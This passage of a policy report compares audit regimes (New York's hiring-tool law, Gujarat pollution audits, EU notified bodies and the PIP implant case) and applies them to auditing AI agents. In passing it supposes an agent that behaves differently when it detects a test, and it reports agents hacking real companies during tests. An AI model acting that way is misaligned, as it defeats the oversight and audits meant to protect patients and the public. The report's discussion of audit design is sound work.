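Missing data was a bigger problem than low ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several the auditor had this information for less than half of the applicants. The effect on a ratio can be large. In the example above, suppose another 25 applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 125, or 32%, and their ratio would drop to 0.64. If all 25 were women and the tool advanced them, the rate would be 52% and the ratio 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the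 ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure was 28%.

The law allows invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their tests did not measure how the tool treats people.

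The interviewed auditors said better data was hard to get. Vendors resisted handing it over, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also restricted access. One client had no records of gender and assumed an even split between men and women. The auditors also thought the law's scope was far too narrow and open to interpretation, and one said the first hurdle was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an audit firm, also list data reliability and the impact ratio itself among the law's difficulties.

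The rules leave a lot to the auditor's discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer may exclude particular periods from the data if it discloses the choice. One interviewed auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that give excellent results.

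### Enforcement that waited for complaints

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department relied on complaints, but the city often misrouted them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

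The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out these bias audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department kept incomplete documentation.

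Better-trained staff would have caught some of this, but Wright and colleagues note that the law gave officials no power to investigate proactively or demand documents. The department therefore relied on complaints from rejected applicants, who would rarely know that an employer had used a tool, let alone how much weight it had given the score. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

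Enforcement may become tougher. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train staff, and, where appropriate, interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money and staff under Commissioner Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, and tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement. That forecast covers the department's work in general, so it is weak evidence that employers will face more scrutiny over hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a city still developing its wider strategy on AI and work.

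### A failure of audit mandates, or of this one

Critics of audit mandates can point to New York's three years of few reports, poor data and little enforcement. But the mandate may have failed because employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them and the city waited for complaints.

The small number of audits fits the alternative explanation better. If 23 of 26 employers can say that a law does not apply to them, and no official checks, the result is weak evidence about a mandate that companies cannot opt out of. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also concludes that the law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Companies often judge for themselves whether a law applies to them, but this works only if an inspector can check their judgement later.

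The law's unclear scope doesn't easily explain the poor quality of the audits, because many of the published reports were uninformative even though they came from companies that had accepted the duty or volunteered. A clearer scope would have produced more reports with the same missing data and the same unrealistic median, and employers would still have had the same reason to hide bad results. New York's experience therefore shows that fixing the scope would not have been enough, though it doesn't show that audit mandates must fail.

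Wright and colleagues would base the audit requirement on the tool's purpose, so any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer said it used the result. Both employers in the 40% example would be covered. One drawback is that employers would lose a reason to rely less on such tools. At least one company told the researchers that it had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. The extra cost should be tolerable, since employers that use the same tool can already share an audit if they contribute their own data.

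Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. A city could go further and require every employer that uses a scoring tool to file either an audit or a signed statement of why it needs none. A company known to use such a tool would then be in breach if it filed nothing, and officials would have a specific claim to investigate if it filed a false statement. This filing requirement is less necessary under Illinois's audit law because that law's thresholds are computing power and revenue.

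Lawmakers can also regulate the outcome directly. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, separate from the state's audit law, have prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Such a ban attaches a consequence to an audit's findings, which Local Law 144 does not, though someone still has to detect the discrimination.

### What carries over to agents

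A law on agents could easily repeat New York's mistake in defining which tools need an audit. Suppose a state required audits only for medical agents that "substantially replace" a physician's judgement. A clinic could have a physician look at each of the agent's prescription renewals for three seconds, click to approve it, and declare the agent exempt. If the law instead covered any agent that prepares prescription renewals, the clinic would need an audit no matter how long the physician looked. The problem with vendors would also recur, because a clinic that rents an agent may have no right to the records its auditor needs.

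New York's definitions also fit agents badly. The rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. The law would probably not cover a recruiting agent that searched thousands of online profiles and chose 50 people to invite, because those people had not applied. It might also not cover an agent that wrote a prose summary of each résumé without a score or recommendation, even if the summaries influenced the manager's choice.

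The impact ratio is of limited use for agents. Most tools under Local Law 144 give each person one score for a human to consider, so an auditor has a clear result to count, but an agent may take dozens of different actions for one person. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent bias audits concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring, so it samples agents' everyday activities to look for disparities those audits would miss.

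Equal treatment is also only part of what matters when an agent acts on its own. An auditor could compare the shares of renewals that the prescription agent approves for men and for women, and a large gap would be worth investigating. But if the agent sent the wrong dose to 5% of the men and 5% of the women, the impact ratio for correct doses would be 1.00, the same as if it had made no dosing errors.

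## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

In New York and Illinois, the company under audit hires its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. When someone other than the plant chose and paid the auditors and re-checked part of their work, auditors falsely reported legal pollution levels about 80% less often, and the plants released less water pollution.

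### Auditors hired by the plants

Gujarat's High Court created the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

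The Board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Despite these rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but the plants in the study that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 ($480) on average.

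The Board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then sued to end the audits because the Board never acted on them. In 2010 the High Court ruled against the manufacturers and ordered the Board to put the data to "meaningful use", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

To find out how wrong the reports were, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements without warning. The table shows the results for particles in chimney smoke at plants under the old rules. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

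| Reading | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the engineers' readings did not. If plants had simply been spending only what they needed to stay legal, both sets of readings would have bunched there. The engineers also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

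### What the experiment changed

The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the average cost of a real audit and left a small profit.
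- **Re-measurement.** Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the engineers would visit.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year only, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

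The colleges that repeated the measurements were not allowed to audit plants of this class, so they had no future business from these plants to protect.

### Fewer false reports and less water pollution

By the last season of the trial, auditors under the old rules were overstating the share of readings within the legal limit by 28.8 percentage points. Auditors under the new rules overstated it by 5.4 points, which is 81% less. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules still put 39% of their smoke readings just below the limit, where the engineers found 14%.

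Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under the old and new rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when they worked under the new rules, so the result cannot be explained by more honest firms choosing to join the new scheme. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it accurately under the old rules.

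About six months after the final audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution, 0.05, was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, reports a single 28% fall for air and water pollutants without separating the two. Part of the average reduction comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the overall effect shrank to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

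The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, many of which remained over the limit. The Board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad report risked a heavy penalty, so better auditors alone may not make a large AI developer more careful if the fine is tiny relative to its revenue.

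The new rules also did nothing about plants that filed no audit. Roughly 30% of plants in each group filed none in a given year, and some, like many New York employers, said the requirement did not apply to them.

The researchers estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which part of the package worked

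The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-measurement together, so the trial is good evidence for the package but weak evidence for any one part. A legislature that paid auditors from a central pool but let companies keep choosing them could not cite Gujarat as proof that its law would work.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their readings, they can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If someone checks the readings but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

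The trial also provides some separate evidence on pay for accuracy. When this pay began, reported pollution in the new-rules group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, interrupting a steady decline. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence on re-measurement is tentative too. Late in the trial, engineers began to re-check some old-rules plants, and audit firms whose clients had just been re-checked reported more accurately at other old-rules plants.

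A regulator can assign auditors at random and still use its own judgment to choose which sites to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) studied the Board's own inspections. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the Board expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. In simulations, the inspections the Board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the Board's information was poor. A health regulator could therefore choose the prescription agent's auditor by lot and still order extra audits of clinics with many complaints.

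### Payment, rotation and training in other industries

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The audits found an average of 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand buying the goods did, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Teams reported about 2% more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken, while a graduate degree made no clear difference. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed ones.

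This study was not an experiment, and nobody re-inspected the factories, so a higher count might partly reflect fussier auditors. Still, the effect of payment was much smaller than the effect of Gujarat's whole package of changes. The two studies measure different things, but one likely reason for the gap is that the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that pays for an audit but cannot choose a lenient auditor has less influence over the result.

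Companies seem to choose lenient auditors when they can. Bar and Zheng (2019), in *Choosing Certifiers*, found that food manufacturers were more likely to pick certifiers they perceived as lenient, judged by the share of high grades each certifier had recently given. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites a study of 95 carbon offset projects that had significantly overstated their climate benefits. Of the active auditors approved by the registry Verra, 64% had validated at least one of those projects. This figure does not show how often auditors fail, since an auditor could have approved one bad project among hundreds, but it suggests the problem is not limited to a few firms. According to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025), the researchers blame unconscious bias as well as money. A signed declaration of independence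 would do little to prevent unconscious bias.

Raji and colleagues cite the Gujarat trial to argue that audited companies should ideally neither select nor directly pay their AI auditors. They also cite evidence that financial auditors do worse work when a client seems willing to buy other services from them later.

The case for rotation is less clear. Zheng and Bar (2023), in *Certifier competition and audit grades*, found that food manufacturers got lower grades at their first certification than later, but the manufacturers may simply have improved. Short and colleagues controlled for how many audits a factory had already had, and returning auditors still reported fewer violations. But the effect is small, at 4%, and a new auditor has to learn everything from scratch.

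### What India adopted

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice. Plants still pay, but the price is fixed. J-PAL does not specify whether routine re-measurement and pay for accuracy continued. The trial does not show that random assignment works without them. Plants across Gujarat have since installed devices that send live readings of particle emissions to the regulator.

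National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment and bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work. They leave fees to later guidelines. Under another clause, an auditor's tasks include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. If officials read that clause broadly, companies could go back to choosing their auditors.

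### Finding auditors to assign

Random assignment needs enough competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second. The pool of auditors for frontier AI is far smaller, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding everyone with a financial tie to a developer could leave too few people. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members own them if they disclose it. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts fewer conflicts of interest if a public body appoints private auditors, but also more bureaucracy, which could delay audits and limit their supply.

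It also makes little sense to replace an auditor every year if the auditor needs months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must invest in learning about a client. Short and colleagues studied returning individuals rather than returning firms, so a regulator could assign a firm for several years and require it to change the people on the team.

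### How to re-measure an AI agent

Re-measurement is harder to apply to AI agents. An engineer can put a probe back into the same chimney, but an agent may give two different answers to the same request.

Variation alone is manageable. Chimney readings vary too, so nobody expected the engineers' numbers to match the auditors' exactly. Over many readings, an honest auditor's errors should fall on both sides of the engineers' readings and roughly cancel out, while the errors of an auditor who favours clients fall mostly on one side.

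Suppose an auditor gives the prescription agent 200 invented patients who all need a physician and reports that it referred 196 of them. Another team runs the same cases on the same version and counts 180. If the agent's underlying behaviour had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand comparisons, so the regulator should ask to see the auditor's logs. With only 20 patients, counts of 20 and 18 could easily differ by chance. The clinic would have to keep the exact version the auditor tested until the second team finished.

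A worse problem arises if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Both teams might then count 196 referrals while the agent refers far fewer real patients, and their agreement would make a wrong result look reliable. In Gujarat's simpler version of this problem, plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters or turn down the boiler for the day. The engineers' unannounced visits made that harder.

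Checking work an agent has already done is probably the closest equivalent to an unannounced visit. A regulator could draw 300 of last month's renewals at random, ask independent pharmacists to decide each case from the records available at the time, and compare their decisions with the agent's. The agent couldn't have behaved differently for the test, because it was treating real patients when it made those decisions. This works only if the clinic can't alter the records, so the regulator would want tamper-evident logs or a comparison with the pharmacies' own files.

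Random samples can also miss rare dangers. If one patient in a thousand takes a dangerous combination of drugs, a random sample of 300 patients has a 74% chance of including none of them. The regulator could test those cases by sending invented patients through the live service and cancelling any prescriptions before a pharmacy filled them. The invented patients would need convincing identities and medical records, or the agent might recognise them too.

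An audit of a whole developer offers much less to re-measure than a pollution audit. The Gujarat researchers could analyse 13,170 readings from auditors' reports, but Illinois will get one opinion per large developer per year. Two honest auditors could read the same files and disagree about whether the company "substantially complied".

Duflo and colleagues mention a proposal from economic theory that could help. The person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could give an auditor a copy of the prescription agent with one safeguard switched off, such as the rule that it wait for the pharmacy record. If the auditor reported no problem, the regulator would know the audit had failed, even if the agent's answers varied from run to run. The clinic would have to help prepare the copy, and if it had also chosen the auditor, it would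 have good reason to warn the auditor about the test.

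## Notified bodies: from breast implants to the EU AI Act

For decades the EU has let manufacturers hire private certifiers to check lifts, boilers, pacemakers and other products that can injure people. EU law calls these certifiers notified bodies, and the AI Act gives them a role for some AI systems. In their best-known failure, a French company sold breast implants containing unapproved silicone for more than seven years while a large German notified body kept renewing the company's certificates.

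### How a notified body gets its work

Each EU country designates notified bodies, most of them private companies, for particular kinds of product. A national authority examines a body's competence and independence, then "notifies" the European Commission and the other member states. After that, the body's certificates are valid across the EU.

The manufacturer chooses one of the notified bodies designated for its product, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. Once the manufacturer has the certificate, it can put the CE mark on the product and sell it in any EU country. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 according to who controls the auditor. A notified body would get a 2, the grade for a separate organisation that the audited company pays. A 3 requires someone other than the audited company to appoint and pay the auditor, as in the Gujarat trial.

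According to the National Law Review, a notified body assessing a high-risk medical device audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines the product's design, and carries out surveillance once the product is on sale. The quality system is the company's set of procedures for buying materials, making and testing the product, and handling complaints. Much of the work is therefore checking whether a manufacturer follows its own rules, much as an auditor in Illinois will check whether a developer follows its own framework.

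### What PIP hid

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), in the south of France, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. According to *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also approved PIP's implant design, which specified a medical silicone gel from the supplier NuSil.

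A criminal investigation later established that PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002, which the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin describes as home-made and cheap. France's medical safety agency discovered the gel during an inspection on March 16 and 17, 2010, and PIP was in liquidation two weeks later. French courts convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

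The gel could inflame tissue, and the implants risked rupturing early, so health authorities in France and several other countries advised women to have them removed as a precaution. In 2018, Le Quotidien du Médecin quoted a lawyer for the victims who put the number of patients at 400,000 worldwide. Other common estimates are closer to 300,000.

### Why the auditors missed it

By TÜV's count, its auditors visited PIP 13 times, or every eleven and a half months on average. PIP knew when they were coming and hid the home-made gel and the orders for it during the visits. At other times, it took no particular care to hide the orders.

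TÜV's auditors checked PIP's raw materials by looking at purchase orders, and PIP did not hide how little of the approved NuSil gel it was buying. From 2002 its orders were too small for the number of implants it was making, and in 2004 it bought none. The Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence called the mismatch obvious and concluded that it should have led to unannounced checks, which would have exposed the fraud.

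TÜV replied that the comparison was much harder than it sounds. PIP also bought seven other NuSil gels and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much each implant needed and allow for existing stock. TÜV argued that auditors normally check samples, and that nothing had suggested a problem with the gel. It also cited official figures showing that about 0.04% of PIP's implants ruptured between 2002 and 2007, which was typical of the industry. These arguments might excuse an auditor for missing one year of low purchases, but they are less convincing for a year in which the factory made implants and bought no approved gel.

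The auditors were also close to their client. Most worked for TÜV's French sister company, which managed the commercial relationship with PIP and set the certifier's fee. The Cour de cassation upheld a finding that the auditors had played down problems they had themselves recorded in sterilisation and complaint handling, and had recommended keeping the certificate. One auditor had joined a training course at PIP, which got PIP a 31% discount. TÜV denied that any of this compromised the auditors' independence.

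An auditor of the prescription agent could make a comparison like the one for gel, checking the number of renewals in the clinic's log against the number of prescriptions pharmacies received from the agent. If the pharmacies had received more, the log would be incomplete, even if it looked orderly during the audit.

### What TÜV owed the patients

PIP had no money left to compensate anyone. Its insurance paid out at most €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, a French legal analysis. So patients and distributors sued the certifier.

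One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. The EU court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and left it to national law to decide when patients could claim compensation. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year.

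The French cases took longer. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court overturned that judgment, and the Cour de cassation ordered a new appeal in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). The Paris court then held TÜV liable from September 2006. Appeal courts ruling within months of each other reached very different conclusions, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out.

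In May 2023 the Cour de cassation ruled against TÜV on the main point, finding that the missing gel purchases and the repeated problems with sterilisation and complaints called for an unannounced visit. It also found the Paris court too lenient about the starting date, at least towards one distributor, because the purchasing gap had been visible since 2004. The judges allowed claims from patients outside the EU, who had also relied on the CE mark.

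If auditors have to look further only when they find evidence of a problem, those who examine less are less likely to find anything that triggers this duty. The French courts limited this problem by holding TÜV responsible for what its auditors could have worked out from documents they had already seen, but could do little about documents that an auditor never requested.

### The 2017 reform and the shortage that followed

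The Commission had recommended unannounced audits in 2013, but Informa Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the Court of Justice's ruling created doubt about whether notified bodies had to make them. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 removed the doubt by requiring notified bodies to visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years and to keep the schedule secret. PIP's fraud lasted almost seven and a half years, so at least one such visit would have taken place during it.

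Several other rules seem to be responses to PIP. For devices in the highest risk class, the notified body must, where appropriate, check that the quantities of materials match the number of finished devices. A lead auditor should generally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier refusal. This makes it harder to shop around for a lenient certifier, although the manufacturer still chooses and pays the body.

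The EU also made designation stricter. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority in examining each applicant, which makes it harder for one country to approve weak certifiers that then work across the EU. Existing notified bodies had to reapply under these rules, and manufacturers needed new certificates for devices that had been on sale for years.

This created a long queue for certification. The EU had about 80 notified bodies for devices in the early 2010s, but only about three dozen had qualified under the new regulation by late 2022. By October of that year they had received about 8,100 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates. Hospitals and manufacturers warned that safe devices would disappear from the market because notified bodies had not had time to certify them.

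Lawmakers responded by postponing the deadlines. They moved the regulation's start from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2023 they extended many old certificates from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, if the manufacturer applied for a new one in time. A breast implant with an old certificate can therefore stay on sale until almost 18 years after the PIP inspection.

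### Which agents need a notified body

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. The second covers AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and managing power supplies. Article 43 sets out who must check each system before its provider (the Act's word for the developer) puts it on the market. The Act has no separate category for agents, so the rules for an agent depend on what it is for.

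| Agent | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Identifies people by their faces | A notified body, or the provider itself if it has fully applied official EU standards |
| Ranks job applicants or scores borrowers | The provider |
| Performs a safety function in an electricity network | The provider |
| Renews prescriptions | Probably a notified body for medical devices |
| Controls a safety function in a factory machine | Depends on the EU's machinery rules |
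| Pays a company's suppliers | Probably nobody, because the list does not include ordinary payments |

The prescription agent would probably count as a medical device in the EU, because it applies clinical guidelines to decide whether a treatment should continue. Device law places software that informs treatment decisions in at least the second of four risk classes, which requires assessment by a notified body. During that assessment, the same body would also check whether the agent meets the AI Act's requirements.

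*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's amendment to the AI Act, confirms that biometric systems are the only listed uses that can require a notified body. For the other uses, the provider reviews its own quality system and technical documents and signs a declaration. A provider can also decide that a listed system poses too little risk to count as high-risk, but it must then document its reasons and register the system in an EU database so that officials know whom to question. New York employers, by contrast, can exempt themselves from bias audits without telling anyone.

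A notified body that assesses an AI system can see the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If nothing else settles the matter, it can also ask for the trained model. It audits the provider periodically, but the procedure does not require unannounced audits. The prescription agent's provider would still get unannounced audits under device law, while the provider of a face-recognition agent might never have one.

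The 2026 amendment also introduced codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body may assess. The last code, for emerging technologies that no other code covers, includes "agentic AI". A body designated only for image-analysis software could not assess an agent. This restriction is sensible, but few certifiers are likely to have the experience to qualify soon.

Under the amendment, providers of some systems cannot choose their notified body. If the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the company applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body. The provider pays the body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the work immediately if the body performs badly. This arrangement resembles the Gujarat reform, but it will rarely apply because it excludes AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and the other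 listed uses, except biometrics, need no notified body.

### Logs, human oversight and later changes

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. For most systems, the provider decides which events those are. The Act does not require tamper-evident logs, and Article 26 lets the deployer delete them after six months unless another law requires longer storage. An auditor who came once a year could find half the year's records gone.

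Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and suspend the system and report the problem if it becomes dangerous.

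These rules don't require a person to approve each action, so a clinic could probably comply by having a nurse watch a dashboard with a stop button while the agent sent hundreds of prescriptions. Requiring approval for every action could also fail, because, as Reed and colleagues warn, people who check an AI's suggestions may eventually just rubber-stamp them.

A system needs a new assessment if a change that the original assessment did not foresee affects its compliance. This rule works well enough when a provider installs a new model, but it is less clear what should happen when an agent's behaviour shifts gradually over many interactions. Reed and colleagues call this "runtime behavioural drift", a term they take from Nannini and colleagues' *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Because nobody has decided to change the system, the need for another assessment may go unnoticed.

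None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said this was mainly because the technical standards were late and the national authorities that supervise the system were late being set up. Notified bodies for existing products may assess AI under their old designation for now, but must apply for a new one by January 28, 2028.

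A system on the market before its deadline is exempt from most of the rules until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then describe later changes as minor.

### The models underneath, and the OpenAI and Anthropic cases

General-purpose models such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT have separate rules, which do not involve notified bodies. The Commission's AI Office supervises their developers and has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever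 is higher.

These experts would be more independent than a notified body because the Commission would choose them. But Article 92 allows evaluations without requiring them, so a developer could go years without one. Officials have shown some willingness to use the power. In June 2026 a Commission spokesperson told reporters that the new powers would secure access to Anthropic's Mythos model if necessary, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

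Routine outside testing comes from the Commission's voluntary 2025 code of practice. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to have independent evaluators test each model for serious risks. They may skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

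The first big test of the AI Office's powers concerns agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later Anthropic said that Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office was adding 38 staff at the time (Fortune, 2026). By December 6 the Commission was assessing both companies' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations before the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

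The companies may have a defence in the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though the exemption is in dispute (MLex, 2026). If it covers these incidents, the Act does not apply to some of the most dangerous things that agents have done so far. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers are also contesting the Act's reach.

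There are reasonable arguments on the other side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real companies. The developers could answer that they meant to keep the tests isolated, so the agents' escape did not make these real-world tests. The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market, so it would not cover any of the models involved that were already on sale. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which suggests that developers must manage serious risks well before release. A court may have to decide, unless lawmakers amend the exemption first.

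### Should providers assess themselves?

The AI Act justifies self-assessment on the grounds that certifiers have little experience with AI outside regulated products. A certifier who does not understand agents could approve a dangerous one and give its buyers false confidence. The shortage of device certifiers also shows how a mandate can keep useful products off the market. Requiring a notified body to assess every hiring or credit-scoring agent could create a similar backlog before any certifier has learned to assess them.

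Cost is a weaker argument. In 2021 the Commission estimated that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500, or 2–4% of the price of an average system (about €170,000). Agents that change often could cost considerably more to assess, since each major change might require a new assessment.

In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) respond to both arguments as they apply to general-purpose models. They compare self-assessment to letting developers write and grade their own exams, and ask why syringes and boilers need an outside check if AI models do not. They consider the cost minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. Without outside checks, they argue, the burden shifts to small firms that build products on these models and cannot force a large developer to prove its claims. Because assessors are scarce, they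 proposed making outside assessment the default and exempting a developer only after a four-week search for an assessor had failed, the same length as the code's 20 working days.

The PIP case complicates the comparison with syringes. PIP had an outside certifier throughout the fraud, but a government inspection found the unapproved gel. Still, courts could examine the certifier's records, and patients had a solvent company to sue. If a hiring agent's provider does its own assessment badly, there may be no outsider who saw the evidence before the agent went on sale.

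The AI Act allows the Commission to extend notified-body assessment to the other listed uses, considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Waiting for capacity could delay the change indefinitely, since certifiers have little reason to hire AI specialists for assessments that nobody has to buy. Hannes Snellman's *Notification of Conformity Assessment Bodies* shows that under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, member states must strive to have enough notified bodies by December 11, 2026, a year before manufacturers' main duties begin. A similar date for AI could prevent that delay by giving certifiers a reason to train people in advance.

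## Aircraft: delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

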